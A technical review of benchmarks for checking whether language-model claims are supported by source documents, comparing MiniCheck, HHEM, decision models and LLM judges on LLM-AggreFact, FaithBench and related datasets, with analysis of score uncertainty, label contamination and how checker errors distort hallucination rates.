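The researchers behind *MiniCheck* built the benchmark in 2024 from ten existing datasets. Almost all the claims come from language models, and the researchers left out datasets in which people had inserted errors on purpose. They divided four of the datasets into development and test halves themselves, keeping all answers to the same question in one half. RAGTruth joined later as the eleventh dataset and more than doubled the test set, from about 13,000 claims to 29,320. Hobbs and Hinson list the number of claims with each label:

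| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles, several sentences long | 501 | 57 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence summaries of news articles | 285 | 273 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 554 | 172 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of public meetings | 622 | 150 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers by AI search engines | 789 | 299 |
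| LFQA | Long answers based on retrieved documents | 1,121 | 790 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions written by experts | 2,971 | 731 |
| REVEAL | Steps in language models' reasoning | 400 | 1,310 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic facts from language models' answers | 376 | 1,190 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences, with the pages they cite | 111 | 247 |
| RAGTruth | Responses based on supplied documents | 15,102 | 1,269 |

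### How the score weights the datasets

The benchmark first calculates balanced accuracy for each dataset, then takes the plain average:

benchmark score = (balanced accuracy on dataset 1 + … + balanced accuracy on dataset 11) / 11

RAGTruth's 16,371 claims therefore count as much as WiCE's 358. Without this rule, the benchmark would mostly measure how well a checker does on RAGTruth. A program that accepts every claim would judge about 77.9% of the test claims correctly but score 50% on the benchmark.

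The drawback is that a few claims affect the score heavily. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more raises the benchmark score by 0.08 points (100 / (2 × 57 × 11)). In RAGTruth, catching one more unsupported claim raises it by 0.004 points, and accepting one more supported claim raises it by 0.0003.

Pooling all the claims before calculating balanced accuracy can change a checker's score considerably. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev, the cheap model from the PremiseCheck study, on 495 claims from the development half, 45 from each dataset. Jev scored 73.3% by the benchmark's method and 79.3% when the claims were pooled. A checker can raise its pooled score by accepting more claims in datasets where most claims are supported, even if it can't tell which claims within a dataset are unsupported.

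### From GPT-4 to decision models

In 2024, GPT-4 had the highest average on the original ten datasets, just ahead of MiniCheck-FT5. Claude 3 Opus was third at 74.1%. MiniCheck-FT5 outperformed AlignScore, the best of the earlier small checkers, on six datasets and was statistically tied with it on the other four.

GPT-4 and MiniCheck-FT5 had similar average scores, but GPT-4 was 8.2 points ahead on WiCE and MiniCheck-FT5 was 7.0 points ahead on ClaimVerify. A developer checking a search engine's answers might therefore have preferred MiniCheck-FT5, the smaller model, even at the same price.

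Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B took first place later in 2024 with 77.4%. Other systems have since passed it, although Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* still describes it as the leader. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general open model that reasons before it answers, and at least six systems on the leaderboard had passed 77.4% by November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson copied the top six on November 9 and checked them again on November 15.

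The 2024 averages cover ten datasets and the later ones cover eleven. The table therefore also gives the average without RAGTruth for the newer systems, calculated from their published scores on each dataset:

| System | Parameters | Original ten datasets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | – |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 74.7% | – |
| GPT-4 (2024) | Not published | 75.3% | – |
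| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| d1-ultra | Not listed | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Not listed | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 78.4% | 79.5% |

Progress has been slow, with the best system of November 2026 scoring about three points higher than GPT-4 did in 2024 on the same ten datasets. Most of the gain comes from ClaimVerify, WiCE and LFQA. On AggreFact-CNN, nimble-v4-max scores 67.6%, lower than MiniCheck-FT5's 69.9%. The smaller nimble-v4 leads Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B only because it scores higher on RAGTruth, and the two are level on the other ten datasets.

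The top five are all *decision models*, a type of model that several companies released in 2026. A decision model takes a text and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. According to Ollama (2026), the answer can be a yes or no, a choice among options, or a score. To check a claim, a developer supplies the claim and the document, asks whether the document supports the claim, and uses the probability of "supported" like MiniCheck's score. Unlike MiniCheck, which can answer only this question, a decision model can also sort customer requests or moderate comments.

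Some decision models are ordinary language models with extra training. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*, an earlier model related to the current leader, is a small set of weights added to the general model Qwen3.5-9B. The leading decision models come from Bespoke Labs (nimble), Cloudflare (Clef), Perplexity (Decider), TypeSafe (Jev) and Liquid AI (d1-ultra).

Their main advantage is price. Do Rosario and Atef paid about $0.05 per thousand claims for Jev and 187 times as much, $8.93, for GPT-6 Astra, a general OpenAI model that they set to use little reasoning. MiniCheck-FT5 is cheaper still, at roughly $0.02 per thousand claims by the 2024 estimate.

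On the 495 claims, Jev scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra 73.8%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.6 points in GPT-6 Astra's favor to 4.5 points in Jev's, so the test is too small to show that the two are equally accurate. The order reverses on plain accuracy, where Jev leads 79.8% to 78.4%. CustomGPT.ai, which employs do Rosario and Atef, sells claim verification and would benefit from cheap checkers.

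### GauntletScore's single test run

The most carefully documented result on the benchmark comes from Hobbs and Hinson's test of GauntletScore, a product sold by Genstrata, the company they founded and own shares in. GauntletScore breaks a claim into parts and checks each part with several "readers", which are models from different providers. Readers A and B are decision models. Reader C is a general model, used unless A and B both rate the claim as supported with high confidence. In the test, C was used for about four claims in five. Evidence against a claim counts only if two readers agree on it.

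Hobbs and Hinson chose GauntletScore's rules on the development half. They then froze the system, committed to a plan for when to stop, and ran every test claim once. During the run they looked at overall scores but not at the results for individual claims. GauntletScore's average was 79.51%, with a 95% interval from 78.47% to 80.53%. Anyone can recalculate the score from the published verdicts on every claim, but nobody else can repeat the run because Hobbs and Hinson keep the code, the prompts and the identities of the readers secret.

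They also publish true-positive and true-negative rates, which the leaderboard's averages conceal:

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted, GauntletScore | Supported claims accepted, Reader A | Unsupported claims caught, GauntletScore | Unsupported claims caught, Reader A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 95.0% | 97.4% | 57.9% | 36.8% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 64.9% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 75.1% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 91.3% | 97.7% | 58.1% | 47.1% |
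| TofuEval-MeetB | 88.1% | 97.3% | 72.7% | 64.7% |
| ClaimVerify | 85.8% | 91.9% | 69.2% | 55.2% |
| LFQA | 89.9% | 94.6% | 88.7% | 75.2% |
| ExpertQA | 60.5% | 70.1% | 59.5% | 51.3% |
| REVEAL | 96.0% | 95.2% | 85.3% | 80.8% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 72.9% | 78.7% | 88.9% | 83.9% |
| WiCE | 71.2% | 88.3% | 92.7% | 83.4% |
| RAGTruth | 84.9% | 92.7% | 90.8% | 78.9% |
| Average | 81.9% | 89.1% | 77.2% | 66.6% |

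A checker with an average near 80% still misses many errors. GauntletScore misses about four in ten unsupported claims in the AggreFact-CNN summaries and the interview summaries, and Reader A misses more than half. Two checkers with nearly the same average can also make different errors, which *Verify with Caution* (2025) examines.

The comparison with Reader A is consistent with the mixed results of splitting in earlier tests. GauntletScore got 15 AggreFact-CNN claims right that Reader A got wrong, and in eight of these it found a wrong detail by checking the summary one sentence at a time. On WiCE, where the claims are already single sentences, it accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for Reader A. In a sample of its errors there, it had often rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with a trivial missing detail.

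### Which gaps mean something

GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points, far less than the uncertainty in GauntletScore's own score. The five leading decision models are within one point of each other, and the leaderboard doesn't include uncertainty intervals for them. If their scores are about as uncertain as GauntletScore's, a different sample of claims could easily change their order.

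The scores are less precise than you would expect from the number of claims in the test set. On AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 69.8% to 83.0%, mainly because the dataset has so few unsupported claims. That dataset accounts for about a third of the variance in GauntletScore's average. RAGTruth provides more than half of all the test claims but contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty, so making the average more precise would take more unsupported claims from news summaries, not more RAGTruth claims.

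A comparison of two checkers on the same claims can detect somewhat smaller gaps, because both face the same easy and hard examples. The results from GauntletScore's run give an idea of the scale:

| Comparison | Claims | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore and Reader B | 29,320 | 2.17 points | 1.29 to 3.06 |
| GauntletScore and Reader A | 29,320 | 1.66 points | 0.80 to 2.53 |
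| GauntletScore and Reader A, without AggreFact-CNN | 28,762 | 0.90 points | 0.14 to 1.66 |
| GauntletScore and Reader C | 2,992 | 0.37 points | −0.66 to 1.37 |

A gap of two points on the full test set is therefore probably real, while a gap of half a point usually isn't. By this standard, MiniCheck-FT5 was clearly better than AlignScore in 2024, and nimble-v4-max is probably better than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. GPT-4's lead of 0.6 points over MiniCheck-FT5 was too small to show that GPT-4 was better.

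These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of claims. The wording of the prompt can also change a score, and Hobbs and Hinson asked each reader about the whole claim in only one way, so another prompt might have narrowed GauntletScore's lead. The lead over Reader C is the most relevant to a buyer because it compares the whole system with its general model alone, and the test found no clear difference in accuracy between the two.

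Results on small samples are much less reliable. Jev scored 73.3% on Do Rosario and Atef's 495 claims and 78.7% on the leaderboard. The claims and perhaps the prompts were different, but the sample also had only four unsupported RAGTruth claims, so changing the verdict on one of them would move the average by 1.1 points. An earlier run of Jev on the same 495 claims differed on seven verdicts and scored 0.8 points lower.

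### Why ExpertQA scores stay near 60%

Checkers' scores on ExpertQA have hardly improved. Mistral Large had the best score in the 2024 comparison, 60.0%, and the six leading systems of November 2026 score between 59.0% and 60.6%. GauntletScore, with three readers, scores 59.98%.

Reader A is more lenient than GauntletScore, and it gains about as much on supported claims as it loses on unsupported ones. Reader A accepts 70.1% of the supported claims and catches 51.3% of the unsupported ones, while GauntletScore accepts 60.5% and catches 59.5%.

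When systems of different sizes, from different companies, all level off at the same score, the cause is more likely to be in the data than in the checkers. The experts labeled 80% of the ExpertQA claims as supported, but GauntletScore accepted only 57% of them and Reader A 66%. An expert may have filled a gap in a document from knowledge of the field, or seen more of a source than the benchmark includes. That could explain why checkers reject so many claims that the experts accepted, but not why they accept about half of the claims that the experts rejected. Some of those experts may have required fuller support than the checkers do, and some of the labels may be wrong, as in the datasets audited for *Verifying the Verifiers*.

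Nobody has yet tested these explanations directly. One test would be to have new annotators label a few hundred ExpertQA claims using only the documents in the benchmark. If their balanced accuracy against the original labels were also only about 60%, better checkers could not be expected to score much higher. Until someone runs such a test, a low ExpertQA score is weak evidence that a checker would do badly on specialized questions.

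### Public test labels

Anyone can download the test claims with their labels, and the component datasets were public before that, so a language model may have seen the answers during training. Hobbs and Hinson can't rule this out, and they point out that the same is true of every system on the leaderboard. The risk also applies to the results from do Rosario and Atef, who used only the development half, because its labels are public too.

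Even a little memorization could change the ranking. Suppose a checker would score 79% on unfamiliar claims but has memorized the right labels for 5% of the claims in each dataset. It would then score about 80% (0.95 × 79% + 5%), a one-point gain that is as large as the gap between first and fifth place.

The ExpertQA scores are some evidence against large-scale memorization. If ExpertQA's labels are hard to predict from the documents, a model that had memorized many of them should score well above the others, and none does. But memorizing 5% of the labels would raise a score of 60% by only two points, about the margin of error for that dataset. A model could also have been trained on other datasets but not this one.

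Developers can also inflate a score without any memorization by choosing the settings that score best on the test. Do Rosario and Atef measured this with a system that uses Jev's answer when Jev's confidence is high enough and GPT-6 Astra's otherwise. The system scored 75.8% when they chose the confidence cut-off on the same claims used for scoring, and 74.1% when they chose it on separate claims. The effect should be smaller on the full test set, but a developer who tries many versions is more likely to find one that scores well by chance. For the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, developers are asked not to tune thresholds for individual datasets, but they can evaluate their own models and submit the results, and they have access to the labels they would need for tuning.

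GauntletScore's frozen run protects against this kind of selection. The system scored 80.1% on the development claims that Hobbs and Hinson used to build it, 79.3% on new development claims and 79.5% on the test. These scores suggest that its rules work about as well on new claims from the same datasets. They don't show how well the system would do on other kinds of documents, and freezing the rules can't remove anything the readers had already memorized.

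### Where MiniCheck, HHEM and FActScore fit

MiniCheck is the only one of the three tools designed for this task, since its researchers also built the benchmark. Its input and threshold match the benchmark's exactly, and the results compare it with dozens of other models.

It is unclear whether anyone has run HHEM on the whole benchmark. The 2024 comparison included seven other specialized checkers but not HHEM, which is also not among the six leading systems of November 2026. The open version could be tested, but it was trained on other RAGTruth examples, which would give it some advantage on that dataset.

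Vectara has tested HHEM on data from AggreFact, TofuEval and RAGTruth, which supply five of the eleven datasets, but its results can't simply be added to the leaderboard. For example, its figure for the newest AggreFact summaries combines CNN and XSum. This can change a score, as GauntletScore averages 75.7% across the two datasets but would get 82.2% if their claims were pooled. Vectara also tested HHEM on whole RAGTruth summaries, while LLM-AggreFact checks shorter claims.

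LLM-AggreFact could test only the step of FActScore in which a language model judges a fact against passages. The benchmark supplies both the claims and the documents, so FActScore would have nothing to split or search for. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers also say that they don't focus on answers from memory about obscure subjects, the kind of answer FActScore was made to test.

FactCheck-GPT comes closest to that step, because its claims are atomic facts. In 2024, GPT-3.5, the model family behind FActScore's original checker, scored 70.8% on it with a different prompt from FActScore's. MiniCheck-FT5 scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 79.9%. nimble-v4-max now scores 80.2%. Replacing FActScore's checker with a newer model might therefore improve its verdicts when the right passage is available. But a better checker can't correct for a search that fails to find the passage, and failed searches were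 the most common cause of wrong verdicts in the FActScore study's sample.

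## How HHEM and MiniCheck do on summaries that detectors dispute

The most direct comparison of HHEM and MiniCheck uses summaries that are unusually hard to judge. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 750 article summaries on which automatic detectors often disagreed, asked people to label them, and used the labels to test 16 detectors.

### Choosing and labeling the summaries

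The articles and summaries come from Vectara's first leaderboard. Bao and colleagues chose ten language models from eight families, usually the smallest recent version of each, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash or Mistral 7B. Some of the articles are easy to summarize wrongly. One states that "Hourglass" is a song by the duo Disclosure and that *Hourglass* is also James Taylor's fourteenth album, and GPT-4o's summary wrongly placed the song on the album.

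The researchers ran five detectors on the summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two Google models, TrueTeacher and True-NLI. They kept the 115 articles with the largest number of disputed summaries, at least seven out of ten for each article. They then removed articles that required knowledge of European sports or contained contradictions, captions or advertisements, which left 75 articles with ten summaries each.

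Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every part of a summary that the article did not support. They used three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Article | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Contradicts the article, or adds something that neither the article nor general knowledge supports | I ordered a pizza from downstairs | The pizza is yummy |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |
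| Benign | A clear addition, but true or reasonable enough for readers to accept | Tesla's Model S is sold for $79k | Model S is made by Tesla |

At least two people labeled each summary, first independently and then again after discussing their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round. After the discussions it was 0.75 for telling unwanted content from consistent summaries, but the labels were no longer independent.

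Each summary received the worst label that any annotator gave to any part of it. The published rates correspond to 424 unwanted, 77 questionable and 74 benign summaries, and 175 with no hallucination. To score the detectors, Bao and colleagues counted the 501 unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and the other 249 as acceptable.

Vectara's definition of hallucination for HHEM includes benign additions. A checker that followed this definition perfectly would reject the 74 benign summaries, and FaithBench would count all 74 as mistakes, so the checker's balanced accuracy could not exceed about 85%.

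### Results for each detector

The last column gives the results of a second test, in which the detectors had to judge single sentences instead of whole summaries:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1 | 48.7% | 42.4 | 50.0% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% | 33.0 | 54.4% |
| HHEM-2.1 (commercial) | 55.3% | 40.3 | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 52.0% | 51.2 | 56.7% |
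| MiniCheck-DBTA | 55.2% | 55.2 | 58.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 50.1% | 49.2 | 55.9% |
| AlignScore, base | 51.3% | 44.9 | 53.3% |
| AlignScore, large | 52.0% | 36.8 | 56.0% |
| TrueTeacher | 52.9% | 37.6 | 51.4% |
| True-NLI | 51.0% | 28.5 | 50.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple prompt | 56.0% | 42.2 | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 56.2% | 39.9 | 52.5% |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | 61.2% | 48.2 | 53.5% |
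| o3-mini, simple prompt | 58.9% | 44.5 | 54.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step-by-step prompt | 53.6% | 32.6 | – |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 52.2% | 30.4 | – |
| o1-mini, step-by-step prompt | 58.7% | 45.3 | – |
| o3-mini, step-by-step prompt | 58.2% | 42.4 | – |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 62.3% | 57.1 | 50.0% |
| TruLens | 61.1% | 51.9 | 50.1% |

The commercial HHEM-2.1 and MiniCheck-DBTA have almost the same balanced accuracy, but they make opposite mistakes. Together, the two published scores and the number of summaries in each class imply these rates:

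| Detector | Hallucinated summaries caught | Acceptable summaries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 9% | 95% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 17% | 93% |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 70% | 41% |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 47% | 78% |

HHEM accepted nearly all the summaries, while MiniCheck-DBTA rejected most of the acceptable ones too. Neither would be much use for sorting summaries this hard to judge. Even RAGAS, the best detector, missed more than half of the hallucinated ones.

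All three MiniCheck models did better on single sentences, the kind of input they were built for. RAGAS and TruLens, which split a summary into statements before checking it, had two of the three highest balanced accuracies on whole summaries but were no better than chance on sentences. They can apparently detect that a summary has a problem without finding the right sentence.

The step-by-step prompt lowered the score of every OpenAI model tested. Bao and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning introduces errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because o1-mini and o3-mini, which always reason before they answer, scored higher than the other two models with either prompt.

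Small differences in the table mean little. In the first version of the study, with 660 summaries, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) reported 55.0% for MiniCheck-RBTA, three points more than in the final version.

### Why these are not average accuracies

Choosing summaries that detectors dispute pushes those detectors' scores toward 50%. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%, however accurate they are on everything else. This affects HHEM-2.1-Open because its verdicts helped select the articles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM, since MiniCheck played no part in the selection and isn't directly affected.

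*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* shows how much the selection matters by testing the same checkers on three ordinary collections as well. For FaithBench, it uses the label chosen by most annotators and leaves out benign and questionable summaries. The balanced accuracies for whole summaries were:

| Checker | AggreFact, newest summaries | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval, meetings | FaithBench |
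|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scores almost 80% on each ordinary collection but 55.7% on FaithBench, even with the ambiguous summaries excluded. A checker's accuracy in an application therefore depends on how common hard cases are. If 10% of the application's summaries were as hard as FaithBench's, and the checker judged 55% of those and 90% of the others correctly, its overall accuracy would be 86.5%.

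Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B beats HHEM-2.1-Open on all four collections, by 3 to 15 points, but it is about 70 times larger. MiniCheck-RBTA is about three times the size of HHEM-2.1-Open and scores slightly higher than it on two collections and lower on the other two. When a language model first splits the summaries into claims, MiniCheck-RBTA averages 68.8% across the four collections and HHEM-2.1-Open averages 67.1%.

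On FaithBench itself, splitting raises HHEM-2.1-Open's score to 66.7%, ahead of MiniCheck-RBTA (61.6%) and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (60.1%). The gain probably comes from giving a lenient checker more chances to reject.

### FaithJudge

The same paper introduces FaithJudge, Vectara's attempt to do better on hard articles. It relies on a general language model, but gives that model examples of mistakes that people have already found in other summaries of the same article. The prompt contains:

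- the other summaries, with the words that annotators marked as hallucinations;
- the related passages in the article;
- the annotators' labels (unwanted, questionable or benign);
- short notes explaining the labels, according to Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025).

The judge then decides whether the new summary is consistent with the article. To test this on FaithBench, the researchers treated each summary in turn as the new one and used the other nine as examples. The table compares the balanced accuracy of six judges with and without the examples:

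| Judge | No examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 68.8% | 84.0% |

When given examples, even the small Qwen model scores far above HHEM-2.1-Open (52.6%) and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (55.7%) on the same whole summaries. The best judge, o3-mini, caught 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and accepted 176 of 203 consistent ones. It was much less reliable on the others, flagging only 38 of 67 questionable summaries and 34 of 84 benign ones. If those also count as hallucinated, its balanced accuracy falls to 77.6%.

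The examples probably help partly because different models make the same mistake with the same article, especially when the article tends to mislead models. With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations but also raised a few more false alarms. The gain was smaller on RAGTruth summaries, where examples raised o3-mini's score from 80.3% to 84.9%.

A poster for *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* shows how strict FaithJudge can be. In its example, Grok 3 summarizes an article about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The article calls the chemical paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic", but the summary leaves out "reportedly". The summary also says that an earlier explosion caused no casualties, while the article says there were "no reports of casualties". FaithJudge flagged both changes. It also flagged the statement that the plant had been relocated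 from Xiamen, because the plant had only been planned for that city. This last flag is debatable, since the article says that the government decided to "relocate the factory".

FaithJudge may also rank language models more like the annotators do than Vectara's HHEM leaderboard does, but the evidence is mixed. The ten models in FaithBench form 45 pairs. In the FaithJudge paper, when all kinds of hallucination count, FaithJudge puts 39 pairs in the same order as the human labels, compared with 29 for the leaderboard. In FaithBench's own table, the leaderboard matches the human labels on 40 pairs. The two papers combine the annotators' labels differently, and the leaderboard may have changed in between.

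FaithJudge's main drawback is that it works only for articles with human annotations. A company whose chatbot answers from new documents every day has no labeled responses to give the judge. The FaithJudge leaderboard uses 511 source texts from FaithBench and RAGTruth, while Vectara still uses the commercial HHEM for its main leaderboard of about 7,700 articles. Annotators would have to label about 77,000 summaries to cover ten for each of those articles.

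The rates also depend on the judge and the articles. With o3-mini as the judge, 52 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 511 responses counted as hallucinated, compared with 31 when Gemini judged its own responses. GPT-4o's rate was 40% on FaithBench articles and 10% on RAGTruth articles.

### Tests by outside researchers

Nine of FaithBench's sixteen authors worked at Vectara, as did most of the people behind FaithJudge. They published poor results for their own model, HHEM, so favoritism is not an obvious problem, but tests by people with no stake in HHEM or MiniCheck are still valuable.

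Some outside tests include HHEM but not MiniCheck among their baselines. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own detectors with HHEM-2.1-Open and others on FaithBench, and *HalluDetect* (2025) uses HHEM 2.1 as a baseline for conversations about law.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, tested both tools on seven datasets while developing a detector of their own. The scores are macro F1, with OpenAI's o4-mini for comparison:

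| Dataset | HHEM-2.1-Open | MiniCheck-FT5 | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 66.6 | 66.9 | 79.7 | 83.2 |
| RAGTruth | 73.7 | 53.7 | 53.1 | 71.9 |
| FinanceBench (finance) | 40.9 | 42.5 | 50.4 | 88.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a text) | 46.6 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 76.3 |
| CovidQA (Covid-19) | 57.5 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 57.2 | 71.7 | 64.8 | 86.0 |
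| SummEval (news summaries) | 61.0 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Average | 57.6 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 82.6 |

HHEM wins clearly on RAGTruth, but Vectara trained it on other examples from that collection. Both MiniCheck models are ahead on the other six datasets, though MiniCheck-FT5's lead on HaluEval is negligible. The gaps are large on the two medical datasets and on SummEval, which consists of whole summaries, the kind of text Vectara designed HHEM for. These results are fairly good evidence that MiniCheck is the better free checker for medical answers in English. We can infer little from them about the commercial HHEM, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

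The three specialized checkers did little better than chance on the financial questions in FinanceBench, where half of the answers were hallucinated. HHEM-2.1-Open classified 50.6% of the answers correctly, MiniCheck-FT5 53.2% and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 54.7%, compared with 88.9% for o4-mini. Many of these questions require calculation. Qwen3-4B, a general model smaller than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, got 58.0% right when it answered directly and 83.0% when it reasoned first, so working through the numbers seems to matter more here than model size.

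## What errors on single claims do to scores and rankings of language models

A hallucination rate or a FActScore combines many verdicts, including the checker's wrong ones. Balanced accuracy alone isn't enough to work out how much those errors change the score.

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can report different error rates. In the earlier example of 80 supported and 20 unsupported claims, the true error rate is 20%. A lenient checker with a true-positive rate of 95% and a true-negative rate of 50% rejected 14 claims, so it would report an error rate of 14%. A strict checker with rates of 75% and 70% would reject 14 of the unsupported claims and 20 of the supported ones, so it would report 34%. Both checkers have a balanced accuracy of 72.5%.

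In general, if u is the true share of unsupported claims and p is the share that the checker rejects, then

p = u × TNR + (1 − u) × (1 − TPR)

TPR and TNR are the true-positive and true-negative rates. The first term is the unsupported claims that the checker catches, and the second is the supported claims that it wrongly rejects. The formula also works for HHEM, with whole responses in place of claims. When a language model makes few errors, most of the errors reported are supported claims that were wrongly rejected. The strict checker would report an error rate of 25% even for a model that made no errors.

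Leading checkers with similar balanced accuracy can still give the same model different scores. On a sample of 2,992 LLM-AggreFact claims, Hobbs and Hinson found that their Reader A accepted 89.5% of the supported claims and caught 67.8% of the unsupported ones, while Reader C accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%. The two readers' balanced accuracies are within a point of each other. But at these rates, if 20% of a model's claims were unsupported, Reader A would flag about 22% of the model's claims as unsupported and Reader C about 32%.

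### Working back to the true rate

If people have labeled enough claims to measure the checker's two rates, the formula can be solved for u:

u = (p − (1 − TPR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the lenient checker this gives (14 − 5) / 45, and for the strict one (34 − 25) / 45. Both equal 20%.

Without the correction, p equals u only when the two kinds of mistake cancel out, as they nearly did in some of FActScore's estimates. They cancel out for the lenient checker when about 9% of claims are unsupported, and for the strict one when about 45% are. A checker that gives the right total for one language model therefore usually gives a wrong total for a much better or worse one.

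Rankings are more reliable than scores, provided that the checker has the same two rates for every language model. The reported error rate then always rises with the true one, so the order is correct, but the gaps between models shrink. If two models have true error rates of 10% and 30%, the lenient checker reports 9.5% and 18.5%, and the strict one reports 29.5% and 38.5%. Both checkers reduce the 20-point gap to 9 points, and this shrinkage makes small differences harder to tell from chance.

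The correction fails when the checker's rates differ from one language model to the next. Ameya Godbole and Robin Jia found large differences of this kind in *Verify with Caution*. They tested five checkers on the development half of LLM-AggreFact: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models. They split RAGTruth into its four parts, which made 14 datasets. In one part, called MARCO, six language models answer questions from supplied passages:

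| Language model | Unsupported claims, according to annotators | According to Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.6% | 26.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.0% | 24.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0% | 27.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.4% | 23.9% |

The checker rejected 4.3% of GPT-4's claims, so it can't have wrongly rejected more than about 4% of the supported ones. For Llama 2 70B, it must have wrongly rejected at least 23% of the supported claims, even if it caught every unsupported one. Correcting Llama 2 70B's score with the checker's error rates on GPT-4's answers would make the score less accurate. If the checker caught 75% of GPT-4's unsupported claims, which is its average for this dataset, the correction would raise the estimated share of unsupported claims in Llama 2 70B's answers from 26.2% to about 31%, when the true share is 3.6%.

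### Similar totals from different verdicts

Two checkers can have almost the same balanced accuracy and still flag different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap between two checkers by dividing the number of claims that both reject by the number that at least one rejects. If each checker rejects 20 of 100 claims and 12 of these are the same, the overlap is 12/28, or 43%, even though the checkers agree on 84 of the 100 claims.

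Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo averaged 77.4% and 76.2% on the benchmark, but the claims they rejected overlapped by less than 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and by less than 65% on 9. The overlap was lowest on datasets where unsupported claims were rare. A developer who reads the rejected claims to learn what a language model gets wrong could therefore draw different conclusions with each checker.

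The totals can also be far apart. The next table shows the results for one of the six systems that summarized interviews in TofuEval. The last column counts a summary as unsupported if any of its sentences is:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on interviews | Unsupported sentences | Unsupported summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | – | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
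| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 72.1% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 68.4% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 68.8% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RBTA are almost equally accurate, but the sentence error rate measured with one is a third of the true rate, and with the other it is more than one and a half times the true rate. The errors are larger for whole summaries, because one wrong verdict on a sentence can change the verdict on the summary.

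A checker can also be too lenient on one dataset and too strict on another. GPT-4-turbo accepted too many claims in the interview summaries, but in ExpertQA it rejected 62.1% of the claims in GPT-4's answers, while the experts rejected 27.4%.

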